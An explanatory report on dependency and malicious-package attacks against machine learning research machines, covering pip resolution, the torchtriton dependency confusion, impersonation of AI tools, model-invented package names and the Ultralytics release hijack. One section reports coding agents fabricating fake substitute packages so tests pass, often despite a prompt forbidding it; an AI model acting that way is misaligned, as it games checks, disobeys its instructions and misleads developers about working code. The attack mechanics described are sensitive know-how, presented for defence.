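# Malicious packages and dependency attacks on machine learning research environments

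## How outside code reaches machine learning research machines

A software package is a bundle of code that one person publishes and others install. Machine learning researchers work mostly in Python, and nearly all the code on their machines comes in packages, including the framework that trains the network, the library that loads the data, the tool that records the results, and the many smaller packages that these need to run, called dependencies. In a dependency attack, someone inserts malicious code into one of these packages, or publishes a malicious package that an installer downloads instead of the right one. The code then runs on the researcher's machine with the researcher's permissions. It often collects credentials, meaning the keys, tokens and passwords that give access to other machines and accounts.

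Installers fetch packages from a server called a package index. The main public one for Python is the Python Package Index, or PyPI. Anyone can upload to it, and it holds nearly 640,000 packages, according to *CHASE*, a study of automated malware detection (Toda and Mori, 2026). Some 700 to 800 new projects appear there every day, and nobody approves them beforehand. Outside security researchers scan packages and report the malicious ones, which PyPI then quarantines or removes, according to its *Incident Report* on two attacks in early 2026.

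Every Python programmer depends on this arrangement. Researchers depend on it more than most because they install a lot of very new code, much of it from other researchers, on machines that hold valuable credentials and can sometimes access a trained model's files.

### From one command to a hundred packages

Suppose a researcher runs `pip install tea`, the example in the *Dependency Resolution* guide for pip, Python's standard installer. The tea package depends on other packages for a spoon, hot water and tea leaves, which may have dependencies of their own. Pip therefore has to work out the full set of packages and choose a version of each.

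The installer pip starts with the names of the requested packages, which come from the command line or from a text file usually named requirements.txt. Its finder component looks up the files available under each name in a package index, which is PyPI by default. If a user adds other indexes, pip pools the files from all of them without giving any index priority. This is how a fake torchtriton package reached users of the PyTorch framework in December 2022.

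The finder offers later versions before older ones, as pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* describes, and picks a file for each version. The file may be a wheel, which pip only has to unpack, or a source distribution, which the user's machine must build first. Pip determines what the chosen version requires only after picking the file, often by downloading it and looking inside. It then looks up each new requirement in the index. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, pip goes back and tries an older release of one of them.

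Backing up matters for security because pip must build a source distribution to learn its dependencies. A version that pip tries and then discards may therefore have already run its build code, and it will not appear in the final list of installed packages. Once every requirement fits, pip unpacks the files into a directory named site-packages, where Python looks for code to load. Astral's *Resolver internals* notes that the newer installer uv also generally prefers the latest versions.

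Researchers choose very few of the packages that reach their machines. *PyPitfall* (2025) traced the dependencies of 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that each had an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones, which other dependencies pull in. The transitive figure counts a package once for each route that leads to it, so the number of distinct packages is lower. The distribution is also uneven, as most packages have shallow dependency trees but the deepest have 23 levels.

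The way a project writes its requirements determines which package versions pip can install. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) describes the notation for three kinds of requirement. A pinned requirement names one exact version with a double equals sign, a constrained requirement sets limits such as "at least 1.0", and an unpinned requirement gives only the package name. Without a pin, pip takes the newest release that qualifies at that moment, so the same command can install different code on different days. Pinning a project's direct dependencies still leaves the versions of their own dependencies open. Fixing those versions takes a lock file, which lists the exact version and cryptographic hash of every package in the environment.

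### When package code runs

Package code can run while the machine builds the package, when a program imports it, and every time Python starts. Unpacking a wheel only copies files, so it doesn't run package code.

A package's code can run as early as the build. Many source distributions contain setup.py, an ordinary Python program that runs when the package is built or installed. Toda and Mori analyze a malicious example, ethereim 1.0.0, whose setup.py replaced the normal installation step with its own. The replacement checked whether it was on Windows, then decrypted and ran hidden code, which downloaded and ran more code. An installer that accepts only wheels does not run setup.py, though the package's code can still run later.

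Programs normally use a Python package by importing it. At the line `import tea`, Python runs the package's `__init__.py` file and whatever that file imports. Toda and Mori cite an earlier study in which 87.6% of malicious PyPI packages ran their payload at installation or on import.

A less familiar route is through Python's startup process. At startup, Python scans site-packages for files whose names end in .pth, which are meant to add directories to the list of places where it looks for code. For backward compatibility, Python also executes any line in these files that begins with "import", and semicolons let an author fit a whole program on that line. According to the documentation of Python's *site* module, such lines run every time Python starts, whether or not anything uses the package. Two other files, sitecustomize and usercustomize, have a similar effect. *Malicious litellm_init.pth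 in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) reports that malicious version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, a library for calling many language models through one interface, used a .pth file, while version 1.82.7 hid its code in a module that a program first had to import.

Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, begins to restrict this route. A package can now declare its startup code in a separate .start file, which names a function inside an importable module. Python 3.18 and later will ignore the old import lines. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), the proposal behind the change, argues that named functions are easier to audit than a string of code on one line, but acknowledges that a malicious package can still run code through them. The Steering Council, which governs the language, said in the discussion of the proposal that the threat of an installed malicious package running code at startup is unchanged. Starting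 Python with the -S option disables the mechanism, but it also stops Python from adding site-packages to its search path, so a researcher's installed packages would no longer load.

### Why research machines take in so much new code

A deep learning environment is a stack whose layers have to match. The driver for the graphics processor (GPU) is at the bottom, followed by CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on GPUs, a build of PyTorch made for that version of CUDA, and extensions compiled against that build. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 research repositories created since January 2024 that have such requirements. Many need custom GPU code, FlashAttention (a fast implementation of a central step in language models), or libraries for training one model on several GPUs. Mismatches often appear only when the program tries to compute something.

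Several habits that follow from this loosen control over what gets installed. PyTorch publishes builds for particular CUDA versions on its own server, so installation instructions routinely tell users to add or switch an index. Compiling an extension on the user's machine runs its build code, so code execution at build time is too routine to attract attention. Researchers who want a feature or support for new hardware before its official release install nightly builds, which a project produces automatically from each day's code. These builds can soon disappear. *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* (2021) found projects that depended on nightly builds of TensorFlow, another framework, that PyPI no longer held.

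Researchers also install code directly from Git repositories, typically because it belongs to a new paper and nobody has packaged it. pip then bypasses the finder and runs the project's build code, at least to learn the package's name and version. The code doesn't pass through a package index, so PyPI cannot quarantine it. If the address names a branch, pip installs the newest commit on that branch.

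Notebooks, which mix code with text and results, often include install commands, and users run these commands again whenever they start a new session. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) found that only about 43% of the notebooks counted (11,818) belonged to repositories that declared any dependencies in a standard file.

On shared clusters, a user's home directory is commonly visible from every machine, and it contains Python's per-user package directory. Python also processes .pth files in that directory, so a malicious package installed there once can run on every machine where the same user starts a matching version of Python. The exception is when the user works in a virtual environment, which ignores the per-user directory by default.

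### How often research code leaves versions open

*More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) provides the broadest count of machine learning code. Wolter and Veeramacheneni followed the GitHub links in papers from three large 2024 conferences, which led to 1,008 repositories for ICML, 898 for ICLR and 1,568 for NeurIPS. At ICML, 90.4% of the repositories contained Python, but the combined share with a requirements.txt or the equivalent file for conda, another package manager, was only 39.2%. Some of the rest may declare dependencies in packaging files, which roughly a quarter of repositories had. The count establishes only that a file exists, so it would include files that list package names without versions.

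*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 380 repositories behind papers on clinical prediction models. It found dependencies listed in 37.6% of them and version constraints in 21.6%, so nearly four in five recorded no limit on which versions an installer might fetch. The figure does not transfer directly to a machine learning lab, because the research was medical and R was about as common as Python.

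*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found versioning problems in 32.2% of papers overall, with the share rising from 12.5% in 2022 to more than 40% in 2024 and 2025. This third estimate is harder to use because it counts unpinned libraries together with vague references to a model, such as "latest model release".

This is probably not unique to research. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) exported GitHub's dependency inventories for 1,000 popular projects in each of ten programming languages. Only 29.9% of the Python projects had a version for every direct dependency, the lowest share of the ten languages, compared with 96.2% for JavaScript. In March 2026, installers downloaded malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times during the roughly two and a half hours they were available. The package as a whole normally had about 1,700 installs a minute. PyPI estimated that 40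 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time.

These numbers describe published code and one popular library, and private repositories inside a lab may be tidier. Still, a researcher who reruns someone else's code is probably letting the installer choose many of the package versions. Incomplete requirements files also leave versions to the installer. *ReproRepo* (2026), an audit of research repositories, describes training scripts that load wandb, the Weights & Biases experiment-tracking package, although the accompanying requirements files omit it. Anyone who follows the instructions gets an error, and the natural fix is to type `pip install wandb`, which doesn't specify a version.

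### Coding agents as installers

Language models increasingly run the installation commands. A coding agent is a model that runs shell commands and uses the output of each to choose the next. Wang and colleagues gave agents a container with a GPU driver but no deep learning framework or build tools, and asked them to make each of the 44 repositories run. The agents had to choose and install the whole software stack, guided by error messages.

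*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects. Only 2.8% of the Python changes added a new dependency, and 82.5% of those dependencies came with a version condition. These figures suggest care, but the 82.5% includes loose conditions such as "at least 1.0", and the study covers only what agents wrote into project files, not what they installed in a shell while working.

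*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on repositories that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private server. The agents first tried a normal installation and, when that failed, usually wrote a fake substitute so that the tests would pass. SetupX, one of the two agent systems, did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt forbade it. For a simpler agent built for the study, a direct rule combined with a clear way to stop and report the problem reduced the count to zero in 16 runs.

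In these tests, agents did not reliably follow a written instruction about dependencies. A home-made substitute is not malware, and nothing hostile came in from outside, but an agent trying to get past an error could just as well try another package name or another index. Real Python's October 2026 guide, *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*, advises making agents ask before they install anything.

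### What the code can reach

Malicious package code can do damage without administrator rights. On a typical Linux machine, a program can read whatever the user who started it can read, and Python does not isolate packages from one another.

According to Willison's list, the LiteLLM malware collected files commonly found in a developer's home directory. These included the .ssh directory, which holds the private keys for logging in to other machines; the .aws and .azure directories, for cloud accounts; .kube, for Kubernetes clusters; .docker, for stores of container images; saved Git passwords; and shell command histories, which sometimes contain secrets that people pasted into commands.

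Malicious code on a research machine can also reach credentials and data used for machine learning. The command-line tools of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, save an access token in a file under the home directory. That token may open private models and datasets. Weights & Biases has long kept its key in .netrc, a general-purpose password file that is also on Willison's list. Other keys are in environment variables, which any code in the same process can read. On a cluster, code running under the researcher's account can usually submit jobs under that account. It can also open the shared storage that holds datasets and checkpoints, which are snapshots that a training run saves so that it can resume after a crash.

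Checkpoints contain a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A neural network uses them in a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns its input into an output. The weights are the expensive part of a model because producing them requires training. The code that applies them is comparatively short and often public, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

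Model weights are far larger than a private SSH key, which takes up a few kilobytes at most. At the common precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes, one with 70 billion takes 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes two terabytes. Lower precision can halve or quarter these sizes. A full training checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone because it also saves the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight.

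## Installing the wrong package: dependency confusion, lookalike names and invented names

Malicious code can't read any of these files until someone installs it. An attacker can register an unused name on PyPI, without breaking into anyone's account, and wait for people to install the package by mistake. Sometimes the package installer fetches a public package in place of a private one with the same name. People also mistype names or trust plausible ones, and language models recommend nonexistent packages whose names an attacker can then register.

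### The torchtriton attack of December 2022

In late 2022, the PyTorch developers were preparing version 2.0, whose new compiler used Triton, a language and compiler for GPU code. They distributed their own build of Triton, named torchtriton, through the index for their nightly releases. To try the nightly build, researchers ran a command like the one in adamcysec's *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*: `pip3 install --pre torch torchvision torchaudio --extra-index-url`, followed by the address of PyTorch's index. The `--pre` option lets pip install pre-release versions. The `--extra-index-url` option adds an index to PyPI without replacing it, so pip looked for every package in both places. PyTorch had not registered the name torchtriton on PyPI.

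Someone uploaded a copy of the genuine torchtriton package with an added compiled program named triton. According to PyTorch (2022), pip installed this copy along with the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December 2022. The stable releases did not depend on torchtriton, so the attack did not reach their users.

The program ran when Python imported the triton package, not when it was installed. PyTorch pointed out that this import takes explicit code and does not happen by default, which probably spared some people. But a post in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* noted that the new compiler was an important reason for trying the nightly build. Anyone who tested the compiler on a GPU was likely to load Triton.

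Once running, the program collected the machine's hostname and DNS servers, the username, the current directory and all environment variables. It also read the system files /etc/hosts and /etc/passwd, the user's Git configuration, everything in the .ssh directory and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes, a limit large enough for SSH keys and access tokens but far too small for the weights of a large model. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* listed password hashes among the stolen data. That seems to be an error, because /etc/passwd lists a system's accounts but no longer holds passwords or their hashes.

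The program sent the stolen data out through DNS, the system that translates names, such as those of websites, into network addresses. Ducklin reconstructed the steps from the program's code in *PyTorch*, an analysis for the security company Sophos. The program compressed the data, encrypted it, encoded it as letters and digits, and cut the result into pieces short enough to pass for server names. It then put each piece at the start of a name under a domain that the uploader controlled. When the machine looked up these names, the requests went to the domain's DNS server, and the uploader could reassemble the data from them. Networks that strictly filter web and SSH connections often let DNS requests out.

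This route is slow. Each piece of a name can hold about 64 characters, so if every lookup carried one piece, a file near the size limit would take roughly 2,100 lookups before compression. Ducklin guessed that the file limits were meant to keep the number of lookups manageable, since an unusual volume might attract attention.

Estimates of the attack's reach are rough. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* counted more than 3,000 downloads of the fake package, compared with about 1.5 million for the main torch package in the same period. iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack* cited the security company Snyk's figure of just over 2,700 a week. The number of victims is unclear from these figures, because mirrors and security scanners also download packages and some users never imported Triton. Those affected may still have been valuable targets.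 As Ducklin noted, the people most likely to install nightly builds include developers of PyTorch and of applications built on it, whose SSH keys may give access to their employers' servers.

### The uploader's claim of harmless intent

The uploader claimed to be a security researcher. The package's PyPI page stated that it was not the real torchtriton and existed to find dependency confusion vulnerabilities. A notice on the domain that collected the data said the data would be deleted after the vulnerable companies had been identified and alerted. In a statement quoted by Dark Reading, the uploader denied intending to steal secrets, said they had notified Facebook on 29 December, and argued that a criminal would have sold the data instead of filing bug reports.

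In 2021 Alex Birsan published similar research, for which he had registered the names of companies' internal packages on public indexes, including PyPI and JavaScript's npm. Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and others paid him rewards for it, according to a comment in the Hacker News discussion *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th*, opened by ivan_z2000 (2023).

The program's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the claim, though. A hostname and a list of DNS servers would usually be enough to identify a vulnerable company, and the notice on the domain mentioned only such metadata, but the program took private SSH keys. It also stored the name of the domain that collected the data in scrambled form, which makes the code harder to inspect. Wiz noted that nobody had verified the deletion. Even if the data had been deleted, anyone who had recorded the DNS requests in transit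 could decode them by extracting the encryption key, which was the same in every copy of the program. Victims therefore had to replace every exposed credential, whatever the motive.

### How pip chose between two files with the same version

According to pip's documentation, no index has priority, and pip selects the best match by version number. PyTorch, and later Wiz, instead explained the attack by saying that PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. Adamcysec concluded from pip's selection rule that the attacker had given the fake package a higher version number than PyTorch's. Dependency confusion usually works this way, but that explanation does not fit the version numbers in this case.

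A commenter in the discussion that ivan_z2000 opened unpacked a nightly build, torch 2.0.0.dev20221230, and found that it required exactly version 2.0.0+0d7e753227 of torchtriton. The part after the plus sign is a local version label, which PyTorch uses to record which revision of Triton's source code went into the build. A later PyTorch script, *install_triton_wheel.sh*, takes the first ten characters of the revision's identifier. Under Python's version rules, a requirement with a local label accepts only a version with the same label. The attacker therefore could not have satisfied the requirement by uploading a higher version, such as 3.0.0, or a plain 2.0.0.

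The same commenter reported that the malicious release on PyPI was also 2.0.0+0d7e753227. The attacker could have copied the string from any public listing of the genuine builds, such as Anaconda's *torchtriton* page, where it still appears. However, Safety's *Torchtriton* entry, which tracks releases on PyPI, lists 2.0.0 without the +0d7e753227 label. Both records could be right if the attacker put the label in the file name but not in the release's metadata, because pip reads a wheel's version from the file name.

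So pip probably had two files with the same name and version, and its documented rule does not settle such a tie. PyTorch's advisory gives no further detail, but the platform labels in the file names may explain why pip chose PyPI's copy. PyPI rejects wheels labelled simply "linux", which other indexes may serve, but accepts those labelled "manylinux", which should run on many Linux distributions. When versions are equal, pip ranks "manylinux" above "linux". If the two files differed in this way, pip would have chosen PyPI's copy, and PyPI would have appeared to PyTorch to take precedence.

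The tie shows that requiring an exact version does not protect against dependency confusion, because anyone can copy a version string. Hash pinning would have rejected the fake, since its contents differed from the original.

The version numbers also help show when the danger ended. An empty torchtriton 3.0.0 appeared on PyPI on 30 December. Ducklin credited it to PyTorch and wrote that nobody who installed torchtriton after 08:38 GMT that day would receive the malware. However, PyTorch learned of the attack only at about 16:40 GMT, and the empty release displayed the uploader's explanation, so the uploader probably published it. The empty release would have protected someone who typed `pip install torchtriton` without a version, but not people installing the nightly build, which still required 2.0.0+0d7e753227. The commenter found that release still available on PyPI after the empty one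 had appeared.

### PyTorch's fix

The PyTorch developers renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered that name on PyPI with a dummy package. They then removed torchtriton from the source code at 22:49 GMT on 30 December, about six hours after learning of the attack. They deleted the affected nightly builds from their index and asked PyPI to remove the malicious release and transfer the name to them. The cleanup missed some builds at first. The commenter could still download one for machines without a GPU, and a reply on PyTorch's behalf confirmed the oversight. The risk was small because that build requested torchtriton only if the user turned on an undocumented option.

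In late February 2023, after the incident, PyTorch's page on the new compiler still told readers that they might need to install torchtriton with `--extra-index-url`, according to the forum post *Triton installation and requires grad mismatch*. PyTorch later stopped using that option when testing its own wheels, but PyTorch's *Do not use `--extra-index-url` in testing wheels* gives a reason other than the incident. The developers wanted to catch packaging faults that can go unnoticed when PyPI silently supplies whatever the nightly index lacks.

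### Reserving names and restricting indexes

The usual defence is to register the private name on PyPI, as PyTorch did with pytorch-triton. This works because only a name's owner can upload releases under it. The placeholder package needs a very low version number so that pip does not install it instead of the real package. Adamcysec recommends 0.0.0 and suggests starting private names with the company's name, which makes accidental collisions less likely.

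Placeholders protect every user of a project without any action on their part, but the project has to think of each name and register it before an attacker does. An automatic installation could also fetch the empty placeholder, which is why tdophung (2026) proposed in January 2026 removing pytorch-triton from the build requirements of Nvidia's Transformer Engine, a library for speeding up language models. *PEP 752*, one of the Python Enhancement Proposals in which the language's developers discuss new standards, would let an organisation reserve all names with a given prefix on an index. It gives Jupyter and Django as examples of projects at risk, since people expect packages beginning with "jupyter-" or "django-" to belong to those communities.

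Users can protect themselves by giving pip a single index with `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI. An index that holds only an organisation's private packages can't supply their public dependencies. Pipenv's *Specifying Package Indexes* cites the pip maintainers' advice to use one index that contains both, which in practice means an internal mirror. Someone without a mirror can install in two steps, keeping private packages in a second requirements file with its own `--index-url`. That file must list all the private dependencies and no public ones that the private index lacks.

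Some installers let a project tie a package to a named index, as uv does with its sources setting. A project that tied torchtriton to PyTorch's index would not have installed the copy on PyPI. But someone first has to know the package exists. People who installed the nightly build asked for torch, torchvision and torchaudio, and torchtriton was installed as a dependency of torch.

### uv's first-index rule

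uv reduces the risk by default. As uv's *PIP COMPATIBILITY* guide describes, it searches the indexes in order, beginning with any extra ones, and stops at the first that holds a package of the requested name. It considers only the versions there. With the torchtriton command, uv would search PyTorch's index first, find the package and never look at PyPI. An attacker who uploaded version 99 to PyPI would achieve no more than one who copied the exact version.

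The protection depends on the order in which uv searches the indexes. Originally, uv searched the main index first, which is PyPI unless the user changes it, so it would have found the malicious torchtriton first. The developers reversed the order in *tweak the order of index priority*, citing dependency confusion and the different levels of trust that indexes deserve. The rule also gives no protection when a package is missing from the private index. If an administrator deletes an internal package from that index, or a user misspells its name, uv continues to PyPI and accepts any package with that name.

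This protection can be inconvenient, because an extra index may carry an old copy of a common public package, and uv will then not use the newer versions on PyPI. In response, uv's *Allow package lookups across multiple indexes via explicit opt-in* lets users search all the indexes while still preferring any compatible version from an earlier one. A user who uses this setting to get past an error gives up part of the protection. For example, if the private index has torchtriton 1.0 and another package needs 2.0, uv may take 2.0 from PyPI.

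*PEP 766*, another Python Enhancement Proposal, calls uv's approach index priority and pip's approach version priority. pip may eventually offer both. In January 2026 Ashutosh0x (2026) submitted code for a "first-match" option that would stop at the first index with a match, while leaving pip's current behaviour as the default. As proposed, the option searches the main index before the extra ones. PyTorch's nightly command uses PyPI as the main index, so a user who switched on first-match would still have received the malicious torchtriton unless they had also made PyTorch's index the main one and added PyPI as the extra.

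### PEP 708, the standard that nobody adopted

Two months after the attack, *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) proposed a remedy that most users would not have to configure. It traced the problem to the lack of a single worldwide list of Python package names. The name torchtriton referred to different projects on PyTorch's index and on PyPI, but installers treated all the files as belonging to the same project. Merging files from different indexes is sometimes correct. For instance, the piwheels index supplies Raspberry Pi builds of ordinary PyPI packages, and its users want them treated as the same projects. An installer cannot tell from the name alone whether two indexes are offering the same project.

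PEP 708 would have let the indexes supply the missing information. The operator of an extra index could declare that a package there "tracks" the PyPI package of the same name. A project's owner could instead list every index that hosts the project, and the installer would accept the list only if all those indexes published the same one. This requirement is the main safeguard, because an attacker who registered torchtriton on PyPI could list PyTorch's index there but could not add the matching list to PyTorch's index. If an installer found the same name on two indexes with no valid link between them, it would stop with an error.

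Had installers followed the standard, installing torchtriton would have failed and the theft would not have happened. Stufft acknowledged that an attacker could still register a private package's name on PyPI and block its installation until somebody resolved the conflict. He therefore recommended that installers also let users specify where a package should come from.

The Python packaging community provisionally accepted PEP 708 in 2023, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip implement it. Only PyPI did, in 2024. Moore, the developer responsible for the decision, rejected the standard in a forum thread in the spring of 2026 (Moore, 2026). A PyPI administrator reported in the thread that projects had filled in the standard's new field 880 times, but 813 entries pointed to source code repositories and only 13 to another package index, seven of them from one user.

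Installers and indexes each had little reason to support the PEP 708 field until the other did, though nobody in the thread showed that the design was unsound. One participant suggested breaking the deadlock by adding the data to Nvidia's index. Moore declined to keep the standard on that basis and argued that its existence had discouraged work on other solutions. He hoped that index priority, which uv already has and pip's developers plan to add, would be a better solution. Another participant objected that index priority leaves each user to set up the right order, which is the burden PEP 708 was supposed to remove.

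As of late 2026, no shared Python standard stops an installer from treating unrelated packages with the same name as one package. A researcher who adds an extra index to pip still faces the problem behind the torchtriton attack, and pip's documentation warns that adding an index this way for private packages is unsafe.

### Packages that imitate AI tools

A user who chooses the right index can still request the wrong package. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular name. For example, the name of the malicious package ethereim is one letter away from Ethereum, the cryptocurrency platform. In impersonation, the name suggests an official product and may contain no misspelling. Dark Reading reported that in December 2022, the month of the torchtriton attack, researchers found a PyPI package disguised as a client for the security company SentinelOne.

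AI companies are attractive to imitate because they release products quickly and developers are eager to try them. On 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek became world news with its R1 model, someone uploaded two packages named deepseeek and deepseekai to PyPI. The security company Positive Technologies (2025) found that they stole information about the machine and its environment variables when a user typed the package's name as a command. It counted 222 downloads, 36 through pip or a mirroring tool and 186 through browsers and other means. DeepSeek's own instructions told Python programmers to use OpenAI's library, so they did not need an official DeepSeek package from PyPI.

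An earlier pair of packages, gptplus and claudeai-eng, stayed on PyPI much longer, for about a year before Kaspersky (2024) found them. Each had more than 1,700 downloads. They promised access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but also installed a program that stole browser data and login sessions. Both gave users a working chatbot through a free demonstration of ChatGPT, so a victim who tested either package would have seen it do roughly what it promised.

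These are recorded attacks with real malware, but the download counts are small compared with those of a genuine popular library. As with torchtriton, the counts also include automated downloads. The likely victim is someone trying a new service in a hurry. Using the install command from the service's own documentation prevents most such mistakes, if the documentation is correct.

### Names that language models invent

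Language models sometimes write code that imports nonexistent packages, or tell users to install them. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone else to receive the same advice. Some security researchers call this slopsquatting. Unlike typosquatting, it can work even when the victim copies the name exactly.

The largest early measurement of invented package names is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, using prompts based on programming questions and on descriptions of popular packages. They compared the packages the models named with lists of existing packages. Of the 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist. Commercial models averaged about 5% and open models about 22%. GPT-4 Turbo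 had the lowest rate, at 3.6%.

An attacker needs an invented name that models will repeat. To test how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never reappeared. Many of the errors were therefore predictable, and an attacker could find good candidates by asking a model ordinary questions and recording its answers. The models invented 205,474 different names in total. Most were not close misspellings of real packages, so tools that look for near matches with popular names would miss them.

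The rates are out of date because the models came from 2023 and 2024, and most wrote their code in a single attempt with no way to look anything up. A current coding agent can search an index, read documentation and run its own code, so the share of invented names in its finished work could be very different. Further training in the experiments also reduced the rate for one of the older models, a DeepSeek coding model, from about 16% to under 3%, though its code became worse.

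Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso showed in 2024 that people install packages whose names models have invented. Models had repeatedly recommended `pip install huggingface-cli`, but PyPI had no package of that name. Hugging Face's `huggingface-cli` command came with a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. The installation instructions of an Alibaba research repository included the invented name, so people who had never asked a model could copy it.

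Lanyado's package was harmless, and Spracklen and colleagues registered none of the names they found. They showed that models repeat invented names and that users install packages with those names, both of which an attack requires, but they did not document a theft. In the torchtriton (dependency confusion) and fake AI client (impersonation) cases, however, malicious code reached PyPI and people downloaded it.

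When a coding agent tries to install a package with an invented name, the installation fails if nobody has registered the name, and the agent or its user learns that something is wrong. Once an attacker registers the name, the same command installs the attacker's package. An agent that checks only whether a package exists will also accept the attacker's package, so a useful check has to cover who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether the project it claims to belong to links to it.

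## Taking over the releases of genuine packages

A hijacked release is a malicious version published under a genuine package's own name. Anyone who installs or upgrades the package without pinning its version can receive the attacker's code. Unlike a fake package, a hijacked release doesn't depend on someone requesting the wrong name or an installer searching the wrong server. Attackers have hijacked several libraries that machine learning researchers use daily, including Ultralytics, LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning.

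PyPI accepts a new version from anyone with publishing rights to the project. A maintainer can upload files by hand, but large projects mostly use a build pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish the software. Many pipelines run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A file called a workflow lists the steps of each job and the events that start it. For years, pipelines authenticated to PyPI with an API token, a string that a maintainer created once and stored among the repository's secrets. An attacker who wants to publish a malicious version can therefore target a maintainer's account, a stored token or the pipeline.

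### Ultralytics: a branch name that ran as a command

The company Ultralytics develops YOLO models, which find objects in images, and distributes them through a Python package called ultralytics. The December 2024 attack began with pull requests, which anyone with a GitHub account can use to propose changes to a project's code.

GitHub can start a workflow for each pull request. Under the usual trigger, `pull_request`, a job for an outsider's pull request cannot read the repository's secrets or change the repository. The trigger `pull_request_target` instead gives the job the same access as one run from the project's main branch. Projects use it for tasks that need more access, such as labelling pull requests or fixing their formatting. It is safe only if the job runs nothing that the outsider supplied.

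Ultralytics used this trigger for a formatting job that pasted the name of the pull request's branch into a shell script. Git allows branch names to contain characters that a shell interprets as instructions. The attacker opened pull requests from branches whose names were commands to download and run a script, and the job ran those commands. No maintainer had to read or accept the pull requests. A security researcher had reported the flaw in August 2024 and Ultralytics fixed it then, but a later change brought it back.

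### The poisoned build cache

The attacker could now run code in a formatting job, which does not publish anything, and used the build cache to get from there to the release. To save time, GitHub Actions can store downloaded packages and other files at the end of one job and restore them at the start of the next. Each stored bundle has a key, and a later job that requests that key unpacks whatever is stored under it.

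GitHub normally prevents jobs run on outside pull requests from writing cache entries that the main branch will use. But a `pull_request_target` job counts as a main-branch job, so the attacker was able to store altered files where the publishing job would look for its cache. When Ultralytics next made a release, the job fetched clean source code, restored the poisoned cache and built a package that contained malicious code. Because that code was not in the repository, reviewing the source would not have revealed it.

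Version 8.3.41 of Ultralytics reached PyPI at 20:51 UTC on 4 December 2024. When a program created a YOLO model, the added code downloaded and started XMRig, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero for whoever configured it. Some victims had installed Ultralytics only as a dependency of a popular extension for ComfyUI, a program for generating images.

Users noticed the mining because it ran their processors at full load for no apparent reason. A program that copied credentials once and then stopped would have given them much less to notice. Google Colab, a hosted notebook service that forbids mining, flagged some users for abuse. Someone then compared the package on PyPI with the source code on GitHub and reported that they differed. The malicious version was removed at 09:15 UTC on 5 December, after being available for a little over twelve hours.

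At 12:47 UTC that day, Ultralytics published version 8.3.42, meant as a clean replacement, but built it with the same pipeline. The poisoned cache was still there, so 8.3.42 also contained the miner. It stayed online for an hour, and version 8.3.43 was clean.

Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, appeared in the early hours of 7 December. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the attacker uploaded them with an unrevoked API token that was still available to the GitHub workflow, rather than through the pipeline. The token may have been left over from before the project changed how it published releases. The failures at Ultralytics were the reintroduced flaw in the formatting job, the unrevoked token, and the lack of separation between jobs that handle strangers' proposals and the job that builds releases.

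### How trusted publishing and attestations work

Ultralytics had adopted trusted publishing, which makes a stored token unnecessary. A maintainer first registers the project's repository and workflow file with PyPI. When the workflow runs, it gets a signed identity token from GitHub that identifies the repository, workflow and source code revision. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the registration. PyPI then returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes, so a thief who copies it has very little time to use it.

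The Ultralytics workflow also produced attestations, signed statements of which pipeline and source revision produced a package file. PyPI had started to support them in November 2024, about three weeks before the attack. To create an attestation, the signing service Sigstore checks the same GitHub identity and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that contains the repository, workflow and revision. The workflow signs the finished file's cryptographic hash with the key that matches the certificate, then discards the key. Sigstore records the signing in a public log designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. PyPI checks that the signature matches both the file and the registered publisher, then publishes the attestation alongside the file.

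The first two malicious versions had valid attestations, so investigators could tell that they had come through Ultralytics's normal workflow and not from a stolen API token. As PyPI explains, this meant the malicious code was either in the repository or had entered during the build. The repository was clean, and the investigation led to the cache.

The attestations were valid because the workflow hashed and signed the package after the miner was already in it. Every detail in the signed statement was true, including the source revision, but the statement did not cover the restored cache, which the build also used.

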